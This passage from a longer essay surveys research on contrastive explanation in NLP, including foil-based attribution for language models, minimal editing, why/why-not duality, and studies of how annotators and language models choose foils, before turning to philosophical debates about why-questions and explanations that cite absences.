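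A language model that predicts the next word is a classifier with tens of thousands of labels. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that with so many labels, an explanation that doesn't name an alternative, or foil, mixes the evidence about grammar, number, tense and meaning. In their example, the 2019 model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to give the most weight to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't explain why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The word "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when it is "walking".

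Yin and Neubig adapt three existing methods:

- *Gradient norm* measures how strongly the score reacts to small changes in a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. It adds up the sizes of these reactions and ignores their direction.
- *Gradient × input* multiplies the reactions by the embedding itself, so a word can count for or against the output.
- *Erasure* blanks out a word and records how far the score falls.

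Each contrastive version puts the score difference in place of the predicted word's score. For erasure, the contrastive importance of word i is

(y_t(x) − y_t(x without i)) − (y_f(x) − y_f(x without i))

where t is the predicted word and f the foil. This is the ordinary importance of word i for the prediction minus its ordinary importance for the foil. The same holds for gradient × input, and in a linear model both methods reproduce the last two columns of the nurse table. It does not hold for gradient norm, which ignores direction.

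To test whether the contrastive versions find better evidence, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which one word decides what is grammatical. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" rules out "himself". Contrastive attribution generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary attribution did, in both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. In most cases, this advantage grew as the deciding word got further from the prediction. Ordinary attribution did not always beat random numbers. The test measures agreement with English grammar, not faithfulness.

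A predicted word can have tens of thousands of possible foils, but they fall into groups, and an explanation for one foil can often cover its whole group. Yin and Neubig clustered foils by the evidence that separated each one from the predicted word. For the prediction "he", one cluster contained "she", "her" and "herself". For "man", one contained "fruit", "ship", "acid" and other inanimate nouns.

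### Editing the text until the foil wins

Attribution can only point to words that are already in the text. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, instead answer the contrastive question by making a small edit to the text that changes the model's output to the foil. In one reading test, a model must predict how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home, and it answers "by train". The text is a letter whose writer promises to meet Ann at the train station. To explain why the answer was not "on foot", the method edits the letter so that the writer promises to meet Ann at her home, on foot.

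The method, usually written MiCE, works in two stages. First, it trains an editor, a language model that fills gaps in a text. MiCE blanks out the words that matter most for a label, according to the classifier's gradients, and puts the label in front of the text. By learning to restore the missing words, the editor learns which wording goes with which label.

In the second stage, MiCE blanks out part of the input and puts the foil label in front of it. The editor proposes 15 ways to fill the gaps. MiCE uses binary search to find the smallest share of blanked words, up to 55%, that produces the foil. If no edit works, the three most promising edits go into another round, up to three rounds in all. The search ends with the first edit that makes the classifier output the foil.

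Ross and colleagues found a successful edit for every film review they tested, changing about 17% of the words on average. The success rate was 99% for six discussion topics, with 26% of the words changed, and 92% for multiple-choice reading questions, with 33% changed. Leaving the label out of both stages roughly doubled the size of the edits to film reviews. One edit changed a review's label from positive to negative by lowering its rating from 7/10 to 4/10, although the text remained overwhelmingly positive. Further analysis confirmed that the classifier relied heavily on such ratings.

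Despite the "minimal" in its name, MiCE may make larger edits than necessary. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it would take too much computation to ensure that no part of an edit would have been enough by itself. They also compared MiCE's edits with people's rewrites of 76 film reviews. The two were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. People were editing to change the correct label, though, while MiCE edits to change the model's output. Still, several edits can answer the same question, so naming the alternative label reduces the number of possible explanations but doesn't always leave just one.

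### Sets that guarantee a label and sets that can change it

A stricter notion of minimality comes from Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They treat a classifier as a set of logical rules about features and define two kinds of explanation:

- A "why" explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. As long as these values stay the same, nothing else can change the label.
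- A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of feature values whose change can alter the output while all other values stay the same.

In both definitions, "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do.

In the running example, which comes from a textbook, a classifier predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The user skips long items and reads a short one only if it starts a new thread or its author is known. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, the classifier predicts "reads".

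There are two "why" explanations, {short, new thread} and {short, known author}, because either pair guarantees that the user reads the item. Ignatiev and colleagues list only the first, but both follow from the rules. There are also two "why not" explanations. One is {short}, because the user would skip a long item. The other is {new thread, known author}, because the prediction changes only if both features change.

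The two lists determine each other. A hitting set for a list of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the "why" explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the "why not" explanations, and vice versa. In the example, a hitting set for {short} and {new thread, known author} must contain "short" and at least one of the other two values. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {short, new thread} and {short, known author}, which are the two "why" explanations.

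Each "why not" explanation identifies a set of features that can be changed to change the output. To guarantee the output, one has to hold at least one feature from every such set fixed.

This result partly supports both sides of the dispute over the contrast claim. "Why 'reads'?" has an exact answer even when no foil is named, so a plain why-question about a classifier is not defective. But the answer works only because it rules out every way of getting another label, and the complete lists contain the same information. Gijsbers's proposal that a plain explanation comes from answering every contrast is close to a theorem here.

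The foil in this theorem, however, is only "not this label", the "rather than not" that Ruben thought empty. Ignatiev and colleagues say that the duality does not cover a named foil. With three labels, fixing enough features to rule out "physician" may not guarantee "nurse", because the classifier could still output "dentist". The answer to "why nurse rather than physician?" is then a different set of features from the answer to "why nurse?", and neither can simply replace the other.

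Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation of both kinds for tree-based classifiers on six datasets. The "why not" explanations were usually smaller, often a single feature, but there were more of them. Their smaller size fits the argument that contrastive explanations are easier to understand, but someone still has to choose which one to give.

### What a named foil does for users and for accuracy

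Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict a model's output, a property called simulatability. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence, two candidate words and, in most conditions, coloured highlights from one of the explanation methods, then judged which word GPT-2 had favoured. The model was right in half of the examples, so knowing the correct word did not help on its own. The study collected 4,000 judgements.

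Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time. Ordinary gradient × input raised this to 64.0%, and its contrastive version to 65.6%. Ordinary erasure raised it to 63.1%, and contrastive erasure to 64.6%. The gains from contrast were only about one and a half percentage points, though Yin and Neubig report them as statistically significant. The effect on opinion was larger for erasure, where the students called 65% of the contrastive explanations useful and 47% of the ordinary ones. The task also favoured contrast, because the students were choosing between two given words and so already had a foil.

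Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, asked whether contrasts help the model itself. In one of their problems, someone with a bag of peanuts and raisins wants a sweeter snack, and the model must choose which one they eat. One language model completes templates such as "Peanuts are ... while raisins are ...". A second, GPT-2 XL, then scores each answer together with each completed template and picks the answer with the higher total score. The explanation comes before the answer, so it is more like a hint than an account of a finished decision.

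The comparison below is with self-talk, an earlier method in which a model generates general questions, such as "What are the properties of a menudo?", and their answers. Each problem has two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Accuracy of GPT-2 XL | No explanation | Self-talk | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, untrained | 54.8% | 55.1% | 60.3% |
| Winogrande, trained on the task | 77.9% | 78.4% | 79.6% |
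| PIQA, untrained | 62.6% | 69.5% | 73.4% |
| PIQA, trained on the task | 80.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% |

The gains shrank once the model could learn the task directly. On a third dataset, with five possible answers, contrasts raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 38.1%. All of these figures come from models that are now several generations old, so they don't show whether current models would benefit.

Paranjape and colleagues also tested whether the second model used the contrasts by swapping the two answers within each explanation, so that the raisins became salty and the peanuts sweet. Accuracy fell by up to about 8%, so the model made some use of the content. If it had depended on the contrast alone, accuracy should have fallen much further. Human judges found 43% of the contrastive explanations for Winogrande helpful, compared with 23% for self-talk. They judged only 43% of the contrastive explanations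 factually correct, so a false contrast can apparently still lead a model to the right answer.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment on what people learn, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. The system recommends pilates for one character, Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists all the reasons for pilates, including its intensity and the option of doing it indoors and in groups. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

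The foil came from a second model that the researchers had trained to predict laypeople's choices. To find the contrast, they scored both exercises on each dimension with an expert's weights and subtracted one set of scores from the other. This is the same score difference as before, but computed over dimensions such as "flexibility" instead of words. GPT-4 then turned the result into prose.

Each participant did five problems alone, 14 with one of five kinds of help, and five more alone. The analysis covered 628 people. The table gives the share of correct answers in the final five problems, adjusted for performance in the first five.

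| Help in the middle 14 problems | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 0.43 |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 0.47 |

The predicted foil led to significantly more learning than the ordinary explanation. It did not improve decisions while help was available: accuracy was 0.56 with the predicted foil and 0.58 with the ordinary explanation. It also did not make people more sceptical, since both groups followed the system 58% of the time when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues point out that in those cases the foil was an even worse choice than the recommendation, so the comparison made a bad recommendation look good.

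The evidence that the foil has to be a good one is weaker, since the predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Random foils were fairly sensible here because most exercises suit a character in some way. The difference might be larger where most alternatives are absurd.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent has the goal of getting coffee and fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. A full explanation of this action has six parts, including the fact that Ann, whose office also has coffee, is out. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts: the agent had its own card, and it prefers to use that one. The method leaves out whatever the two actions have in common.

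If a question doesn't state a foil, Winikoff keeps every part of the explanation that would be relevant to at least one possible foil. This treats a plain question as a contrastive one with all the alternatives as foils, much as a contrastivist would. In simulations, full explanations grew with the complexity of the agent's plans, but the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same size once the full explanations had more than ten parts.

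Contrastive explanations, though shorter, were not always better for readers. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. When he showed them both kinds, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone on a five-point scale. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had received no explanation.

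One scenario in which people preferred the full explanation suggests that a contrastive explanation can omit what someone wants to know. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was flipping it by tossing it in the air. Both actions require a pancake that is ready to be flipped, so the contrastive explanation left that fact out. Someone who had wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have learned only why it used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake.

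Winikoff's remedy is to let users state the foil themselves. The exercise experiment gives some reason for caution, because participants learned no more when the foil was their own choice than when it was predicted, and they felt less competent. However, those participants had already chosen an answer before the system told them why its own was better, whereas a user who asks "why not a toss?" has not made a mistake that needs correcting.

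## Do people explain labels by contrast when nobody asks them to?

Dataset builders rarely tell annotators which alternative label to argue against. If every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", the omission does little harm, because annotators will supply the alternative themselves. Eberle and colleagues, whose work on models is discussed above, also tested this idea on people. They note that researchers had often described contrastive explanations as closer to how people explain, but that nobody had checked. If people in their experiment hear "Why nurse?" as "Why nurse rather than physician?", adding "rather than physician" to the question should not change their answers.

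### One set of biographies, two questions

The researchers took 100 short biographies, now part of the public dataset Medical BIOS, each describing a psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist or physician. Crowd workers highlighted the words that answered a question about the biography. For a nurse, the plain question was "Why is the person in the following short bio described as a nurse?", and the contrastive one added "rather than a physician" or another of the five occupations. Three people answered each question for each biography. The question included the occupation, so they did not choose it themselves.

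Naming a foil cut the average highlight from eight words to four. For example, one surgeon's biography mentions a medical degree, followed by training in facial plastic surgery and in head and neck surgery, "otherwise known as Otolaryngology". Annotators highlighted "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" when answering the plain question, but not when answering the contrastive one.

Eberle and colleagues put more weight on agreement between the highlights, which they measured with Cohen's kappa, as for the film reviews (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Between the two settings, kappa ranged from 0.40 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists. Agreement among people who answered the same question was similar, and again lowest for physicians and highest for dentists. Differences in vocabulary explain much of this pattern. Annotators always marked the specialised words, such as "dental", in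 dentists' biographies. Only half of the physicians' biographies contained "medical" or "medicine", and annotators marked these words in 60–70% of those biographies.

People agreed about as much across the two questions as within each, so Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast.

They found further support in a comparison with models. If people supply a foil by default, their answers to the plain question should match contrastive attributions better than ordinary ones. For the medium-sized versions of the language models RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, both kinds of attribution matched people's highlights about equally well. Over all occupations, agreement differed by at most 0.06.

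This comparison could not have shown much, at least for RoBERTa. Eberle and colleagues also correlated the ordinary and contrastive attributions of three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. On the biographies, the correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. When two rankings of words nearly coincide, a person's highlight can't be much closer to one than to the other. The T5 result is more informative because its two rankings differed. But the researchers cut each attribution down to the number of words that people had marked, which removed the difference in length from the comparison.

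### What agreement scores can hide

A kappa of 0.6 or so sounds like two groups of people giving roughly the same answer. An invented example shows that it is also what one would expect if the foil had a strong and perfectly consistent effect. Suppose a biography has 60 words, and an annotator who answers the plain question marks eight of them. Another annotator, who answers the contrastive question, leaves out the four that fit the foil equally well and marks only the other four. The two annotators treat 56 of the 60 words alike, which is 93.3%. Chance alone would produce 81.8%, given how few words each of them marks. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

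κ = (0.933 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818) ≈ 0.63

Suppose two annotators both answer the plain question and mark eight words each. Their kappa is 0.57 if they share five of those words and 0.71 if they share six. Ordinary disagreement about what counts as evidence can therefore produce the same score as annotators dropping all the evidence that the foil shares with the label. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the words people dropped fit the foil. In the surgeon's biography they plausibly did, if the foil was "physician", since physicians have medical degrees too.

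High agreement between the two settings is poor evidence against the claim that people supply a foil by default. If people already have a foil in mind, naming it should change little, so agreement should be high. The halved length is better evidence against the claim, since an annotator who was already contrasting nurses with physicians would have had no reason to drop half of her words.

Even so, the instructions could have caused the difference in length. For the plain question, Eberle and colleagues told annotators to select all the words that were evidence for the occupation. For the contrastive question, they added that annotators should leave out words that pointed to the other occupation, and asked them to imagine convincing someone that the person was, for example, a surgeon and not a dentist. Anyone who followed these rules would mark fewer words in the contrastive setting, whatever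 they would have done without them. The researchers also screened annotators for the contrastive setting with five easy examples and excluded those who agreed too little with the others, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Another possibility is that annotators read the plain question as a contrast with all the other occupations at once. The plain instructions listed the five occupations, and each annotator worked through 30 to 35 biographies drawn from them, so "Why surgeon?" could easily have meant "Why surgeon rather than one of the other four?" Winikoff's rule for questions with an unstated foil keeps whatever is relevant to at least one possible foil, so it predicts longer highlights. For example, it would keep a medical degree because that helps to separate a surgeon from a nurse, even though it doesn't separate a surgeon from a physician.

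A word such as "patients", which fits all five occupations, could in principle show whether annotators were explaining by contrast. Someone contrasting the surgeon with the other four would skip it, while someone listing everything that supports "surgeon" might include it. But the plain instructions also told annotators to avoid generic words, so they should have skipped "patients" either way. Neither group was therefore explaining entirely spontaneously.

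Eberle and colleagues are suitably cautious in their conclusion. They say that their highlights only suggest how people explain decisions they have been given, and do not show how people reach decisions. Annotators who first had to choose a label might select different words. They also expect that the results could change with hundreds of labels, many of them close in meaning.

### Explanations in people's own words

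Highlights are a poor format for detecting contrast because annotators can only select words and can't write "whereas a physician would...". Free text lets them state a contrast. Before building their system, Paranjape and colleagues ran a pilot study of whether people do this. Ten annotators answered 100 questions from Winogrande and PIQA and explained their reasoning, with no instructions about what an explanation should look like.

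The annotators explicitly contrasted the right answer with the wrong one in 76% of the Winogrande examples and 64% of the PIQA examples. One question was whether to flood a room by filling it with objects or with water. An annotator explained that objects can clutter a room, "while filling it with water floods the room". Another question was whether to work out the upper body or the legs to get strong hamstrings. An annotator wrote that hamstrings are in the legs "while biceps are located in the upper body". Neither the question nor the answers mention biceps, so the annotator seems to have added them only to complete the contrast.

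This is the clearest evidence that people state contrasts without being told to. Unlike in the biography experiment, the annotators chose the answers themselves, so they had just rejected the alternative. However, the task made contrasts unusually likely, because the annotators could see both answers and many of the problems depend on a single difference between two things, such as how sweet peanuts and raisins are. Even so, about a quarter of the Winogrande explanations and a third of the PIQA ones contained no explicit contrast. Contrasts would probably be less common in a task like NLI, where the alternatives are abstract labels that the sentences do not mention.

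An explanation without an explicit contrast can still depend on one. If someone says "because raisins are sweet", the reason works only if peanuts are less sweet, and the speaker may have chosen it because they are. Counting words and phrases such as "while" and "rather than" misses these cases. Experiments on how people learn categories come closer to finding them.

### Glorps and Drents

Chin-Parker and Cantelon (2017) is usually cited for the view that people explain category labels by contrast. As Besch and Gerstenberg describe the experiment, participants' explanations of why an item belonged to a category implicitly referred to an alternative category. This unstated alternative also affected how well participants learned the concepts and applied them to new cases. If the same holds for annotation, an explanation of the label "nurse" could implicitly contrast nurses with physicians.

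Edwards, Williams and colleagues offer separate evidence from a similar task in *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*. Participants saw eight cartoon robots, four labeled "Glorp" and four labeled "Drent". The obvious difference between the groups was body shape, but it sorted only six of the robots correctly. A subtler rule sorted all eight: Glorps have feet with pointed bottoms, and Drents have feet with flat ones. Some participants received the prompt "Try to explain why robot X is a Glorp robot", which names no alternative. Others compared robots or wrote down their thoughts. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they had compared the robots, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("all of the time").

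In the first experiment, with 157 adults, people who had only explained labels reported more comparison (an average rating of 5.51) than people told to compare pairs of robots (4.47) or people who wrote down their thoughts (4.95). But the rating question was about pairs of Glorps and pairs of Drents, so these were comparisons between robots with the same label.

In the second experiment, 497 adults answered a separate question about comparisons between a Glorp and a Drent. The average rating was 5.72 among people who had explained the robots one by one, working through part of one category before turning to the other. It was 5.27 and 5.44 in the two groups told to compare Glorps with Drents. These figures fit the idea that "Why is this a Glorp?" makes people think about Drents, but the support is weak because Edwards and colleagues report a significance test only for both kinds of comparison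 combined. In that test, the difference between explaining and comparing was significant but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. People may also report their own thinking inaccurately.

A third experiment, with 284 adults, suggests that much of the comparison served a purpose other than contrast. Explaining increased comparison among all four members of a category but did not significantly increase comparison between pairs. Edwards and colleagues think that people who explain a label look for a broad rule that covers every example, which means looking partly for what the Glorps have in common and only partly for what separates them from the Drents. A why-question about a label can therefore lead people to compare the item with others of the same kind, which the phrase "rather than" does not capture.

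It is hard to tell from the written answers whether participants were contrasting the two categories. One participant wrote that robot C is a Glorp "because it has pointed feet", which doesn't mention Drents. Another wrote that robot E has flat-bottomed feet "like other Drents" but unlike the other group. Both used the feature that separates the categories, but only the second mentioned the contrast. The researchers found the answers too varied and ambiguous to code systematically, so there is no count of how many participants mentioned the other category.

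Learning a category also differs from annotating with a familiar one. The participants had to work out how to tell Glorps from Drents, so their task required them to contrast the two. An annotator explaining why a biography describes a nurse already knows what nurses are and may just give typical features of nursing, although the list of occupations in her instructions could still make her think of other occupations.

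### Guessing which foil the questioner means

An annotator who supplies a foil has to choose which one. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how listeners choose a foil when someone asks why another person did something. They wrote 15 vignettes, three versions of each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The question could mean why she opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning, or why Sally acted rather than Frank, who wanted cooler air. The versions differed in details such as who was too warm and what equipment was available.

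The 200 participants were split into four groups of about 50, and all of them chose among three options for each vignette. One group saw a why-question and chose which alternative the questioner had in mind, called the foil. The other three groups didn't see the question, and each made a different judgement about the same alternatives. The table shows how closely each option's popularity in those three groups tracked its popularity as a foil.

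| What participants judged | Question they answered | Correlation with choice of foil |
|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | What could happen next? | .58 |
| Closeness | What is closest to what happened? | .62 |
| Hindsight expectation | What could have happened instead? | .82 |

Hindsight expectation differs from prior expectation in that people judge it after learning the outcome. In one version of the window scenario, the air conditioning works well and opening the window does not help much. Before anything happens, Frank seems a likely person to act because he wants cooler air. Once people know that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she was warm too, or wanted to do Frank a favour. The most natural alternative is then Sally turning on the air conditioning.

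In a regression with all three judgements, only hindsight expectation still had a positive effect clearly distinguishable from zero. Prior and hindsight expectation were strongly correlated (.86), so it is hard to separate their effects completely. The wording may also partly explain the strength of the hindsight result, because "What could have happened instead?", unlike the other two questions, is close to asking for a foil.

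When the background details changed, people chose different foils for the same question, "Why did Sally open the window?", so the experiment shows that the choice of foil depends on the situation. It does not show that people always supply a foil, because every option was a contrast.

People now ask language models why-questions too, and Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four models. Each model answered every item 50 times and could output only the letter of its choice. The table compares the models' choices of foil with people's. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the foils that people chose.

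| Model | Vignettes where its most common foil was also people's | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 2.63 |

Random guessing would match people's favourite in about five of the 15 vignettes, so the two smaller models did little or no better than chance. The larger two usually chose the foil people favoured, but their cross-entropy was still poor, probably because the models gave almost the same answer every time, even where people were divided. The cross-entropy between one half of the human participants and the other was 0.86, and a model that spread its choices evenly over the three options would have scored 1.10.

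The models' choices of foil were also only loosely tied to their own judgements of what could have happened instead. Such judgements (hindsight expectation) explained 67% of the variation in people's choices of foil, but 37% for GPT-5.2, 31% for Llama and less for the other two. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may have to state the foil. These models are no longer current, and answering with a single letter gave them no room to reason, so newer models may do better.

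### An annotator who hears only "why?"

An annotator has little to go on compared with someone who hears a question about Sally, because the dataset builder's "why?" does not come from a surprise she could work out. Her best clue is the set of possible labels, and perhaps her own hesitation between two of them. If people choose foils by hindsight, she will tend to argue against the label she could most easily imagine in place of the one given. For a surgeon's biography, this might be "physician". For the race-dog pair, it could be "entailment" for one worker and "neutral" for another, depending on whether they wondered if the yard might contain a track.

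The contrasting label, or foil, should matter most for borderline cases, where another label is a serious candidate. In a clear case, such as a biography full of dental terms, people can explain why it describes a dentist without thinking about physicians. Models show a similar pattern. Eberle and colleagues found that ordinary and contrastive attributions were more alike when the model was more certain of its label, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 for RoBERTa.

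A more direct test of what annotators do would keep the question the same and change the other biographies they see. One group could see nurses' biographies mixed with dentists', another could see the same nurses' biographies mixed with physicians', and both could answer only "Why nurse?" If the first group marked "hospital" more often, it would be taking its foil from the other biographies in the batch. If the two groups marked the same words, annotators would probably be explaining the label without contrasting it with another occupation.

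Until then, it is safest to assume that annotators often, but not always, choose their evidence with other labels in mind, and that those labels can differ between annotators. Two annotators who highlight different words for the same label may therefore agree completely about the biography but have answered different questions. A dataset builder who needs an answer to "Why nurse rather than physician?" has to ask annotators that exact question.

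## Must an explanation of a label answer "why", and must it cite the input?

Even a question that names the foil doesn't specify what kind of reply counts as an explanation. An annotator asked "Why nurse rather than physician?" could point to the word "nursing", describe how that word shows the person's job, or give a general rule for identifying nurses. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2022) finds all three kinds of reply in NLP datasets and argues that they differ too much to share one name.

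### Mechanism, evidence and procedure

Tan adapts his categories from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. A proximal mechanism is an account of how the text leads to the label. Evidence is the part of the text that bears on the label, the same thing as a highlight. A procedure is a rule someone could follow to find the label.

His first two examples concern the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. One sentence of the source text introduces the album, and the next gives the date "it" came out, so the label is "supports". The third example concerns a sentence about "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen", and the label records that the two are married. The last column adds the question each reply answers most directly.

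| Kind | Tan's example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal mechanism | "It" refers to the album and "on July 1, 1997" dates the release, so the album came out in 1997. | Why does the text support the claim? |
| Evidence | The first and second sentences. | Which parts of the text support the claim? |
| Procedure | The words "and his wife" are between person 1 and person 2. | How can one tell that two people are married? |

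Tan argues that "evidence alone does not explain" because a list of sentences doesn't show how they lead to the label. A reader who hasn't realised that "it" means the album won't learn this from seeing the sentences highlighted. He adds that evidence fits no definition of explanation in psychology.

This seems too general, because it leaves out the listener. Jan Faye's *Explanation Explained* treats explanation as a form of communication and compares two replies to the question of why a window broke. "A stone hit it" is enough, because everyone knows that stones break glass. "A fly hit it" is not enough, even if true, unless the speaker adds something, such as that the pane was already cracked. Both replies cite a single fact, and the listener's background knowledge is all that makes the first an explanation. For most readers, the highlighted words "and his wife" would likewise be enough.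 Tan's own example of a mechanism also relies on the reader, as he acknowledges, since it doesn't define "year" or set out the rules of logic. Highlights differ in that the reader must supply the whole link between text and label, rather than part of it.

Procedures are more explicit than mechanisms. A programmer could turn the rule about "and his wife" into code, which would be hard to do with the account of the album. But Tan regards procedures as instructions, and cites the psychologist Frank Keil's remark that someone can operate a cash machine without understanding how it works. The rule gives the right label for Brady and Bündchen without capturing what makes it right, which is that "his wife" refers to Bündchen. In the invented sentence "Mr Lee and his wife had dinner with Ms Ortiz", the words "and his wife" also come between the two names, so the rule would wrongly label Mr Lee and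 Ms Ortiz as married.

A rule for recognising a label is harder to distinguish from an explanation of why the label applies when the rule is also a definition. People can use "The hypothesis cannot be true if the premise is" to recognise a contradiction, and it also defines what makes a pair of sentences contradictory. Tan partly concedes this when he relates procedures to formal causes, the properties that make something what it is.

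All three replies can follow the word "because", so none of this refutes the claim that an explanation must answer "why". But "why" allows too many kinds of answer. Tan mentions a fourth possible reply, that someone provided the label in order to train a classifier. This reply gives the label's purpose and truthfully answers the literal question, but no dataset builder wants it.

### Explanations that answer "how" or "what"

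The claim that explanations answer why-questions has a long history in the philosophy of science. Hempel and Oppenheim begin *The Logic of Explanation* by calling it one of the foremost aims of inquiry to answer "why?" rather than only "what?". People also explain what a word means or how to bake a pie, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard theories set out to cover only explanations of why things happen. Because that restriction was a choice of subject, these theories offer little support for the view that every explanation, including one of a label, has to answer a why-question.

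Several philosophers reject the restriction to why-questions even within science. Shan names Michael Scriven and George Botterill, and gives the example of how anyone can detect a neutrino if it has no mass and no charge. Faye devotes a chapter of *The Nature of Scientific Thinking* (2014) to this, titled "Not Just Why-questions". In his earlier paper he argues that any informative answer to a "how", "what" or "when" question can explain, as long as it relates the fact in question to at least one other fact. The answer "two o'clock" only states the time, but someone who says when the Big Bang happened and shows how the redshift of distant galaxies leads to that date has explained something.

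The usual reply is that a request for an explanation can always be recast as a why-question. Carl Hempel did this with questions about how something is possible. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, gives the example of a cat that is dropped upside down without any spin and still lands on its feet. This looks impossible because angular momentum is conserved. On Hempel's view, the questioner is really asking, "Why did this event, which I thought impossible, occur?"

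Salmon had once agreed that every request for a scientific explanation can be phrased as a why-question, but he came to suspect that he was wrong. His best example is an airliner that crashed on take-off in Denver and flipped onto its back. He wondered how it could have flipped. News reports suggested turbulence from another plane, or ice on one wing but not the other. Each suggestion answers his question, because it describes a possible cause that the known facts don't exclude. But neither explains why the plane did flip, since nobody yet knew which cause was the real one.

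Salmon is less convincing about the mammals of New Zealand. Apart from bats, they are there because people came by boat and later imported other mammals. He says this explains how they got there, not why they came. But it also seems a good answer to "Why are there mammals in New Zealand?", so this example can be recast as a why-question after all.

Faye has three objections to recasting questions as why-questions. First, it easily becomes circular if the test for whether a question asks for an explanation is whether "why" can replace its first word. Second, "How do birds navigate over long distances?" can become "Why can birds find their way?", but the reverse is equally possible, so the exchange doesn't show that "why" is more basic. Third, some questions can't be recast at all. Someone who asks how the universe began wants to know the way it started, not what caused it, which is what a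 why-question would ask.

A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Faye's book stretches explanation too far. Someone who asks "What is water made of?" because she is puzzled that electrolysis turns water into hydrogen and oxygen wants an explanation, but her underlying question is why electrolysis does that. If she only needs the answer for a test, she is asking for a fact. The critic objects that the word "explanation" becomes empty if every scientific question is a request for one, and proposes that an answer explains only if it improves the questioner's understanding.

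Each side accuses the other of stretching a word. The claim that every explanation answers a why-question is true but trivial if "why" covers every explanation, and false but uninteresting if "explanation" covers every answer. The critic's proposal is more useful for labels than either. A new annotator who cannot see why a pair is neutral may only need to be told what "neutral" means in this task, which answers a what-question.

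Salmon also points out that some why-questions aren't requests for an explanation. A mourner who asks why someone died may want sympathy. A court that asks why a medical school admitted one candidate and not another wants the ethical basis of the decision. Someone who asks "Why is this label correct?" wants a justification, as the court does. By Salmon's standard, the sentence about race tracks and yards therefore answers a why-question without explaining anything. In everyday usage, though, a justification is one kind of explanation, and explanation datasets depend on this usage.

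### Labels that rest on an absence

The feature claim has a strict form, in which an explanation must cite parts of the input, and a loose form, in which it may cite properties of the whole input instead. The difference matters for a dataset of online comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. One insult is enough to make a comment an attack, and an annotator can highlight it. But the label "no personal attack" applies only if no part of the comment is an attack, which no single part can show. As Wiegreffe and Marasović put it, the absence of offensive content justifies the label, and annotators cannot highlight that absence.

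Highlighting the whole comment would be sufficient, but a highlight must also be short. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore recommend checking whether highlights can explain a label at all before collecting them.

An explanation can still answer "why" when it cites an absence. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, ask how an absence can explain anything, and suggest swapping the fact and the foil. Suppose one twin gets scurvy at sea and the other, who ate fresh fruit, does not. The fruit explains why the second twin stayed healthy, so its absence explains why the first fell ill. Similarly, if an insult explains why one comment is an attack, the lack of any insult explains why another is not.

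The harder problem is deciding which absence to cite. A houseplant died because Daisy didn't water it. The Queen didn't water it either, but nobody would mention her. Lavelle and colleagues answer that the choice depends on the foil, which here is the imagined case where the plant lives. In that case, Daisy looks after it. When there is no definite foil, there may be no good answer. "Why are we still alive?" has no definite foil because there are countless ways to die, so citing the absence of nerve gas is no better than citing the absence of a meteor.

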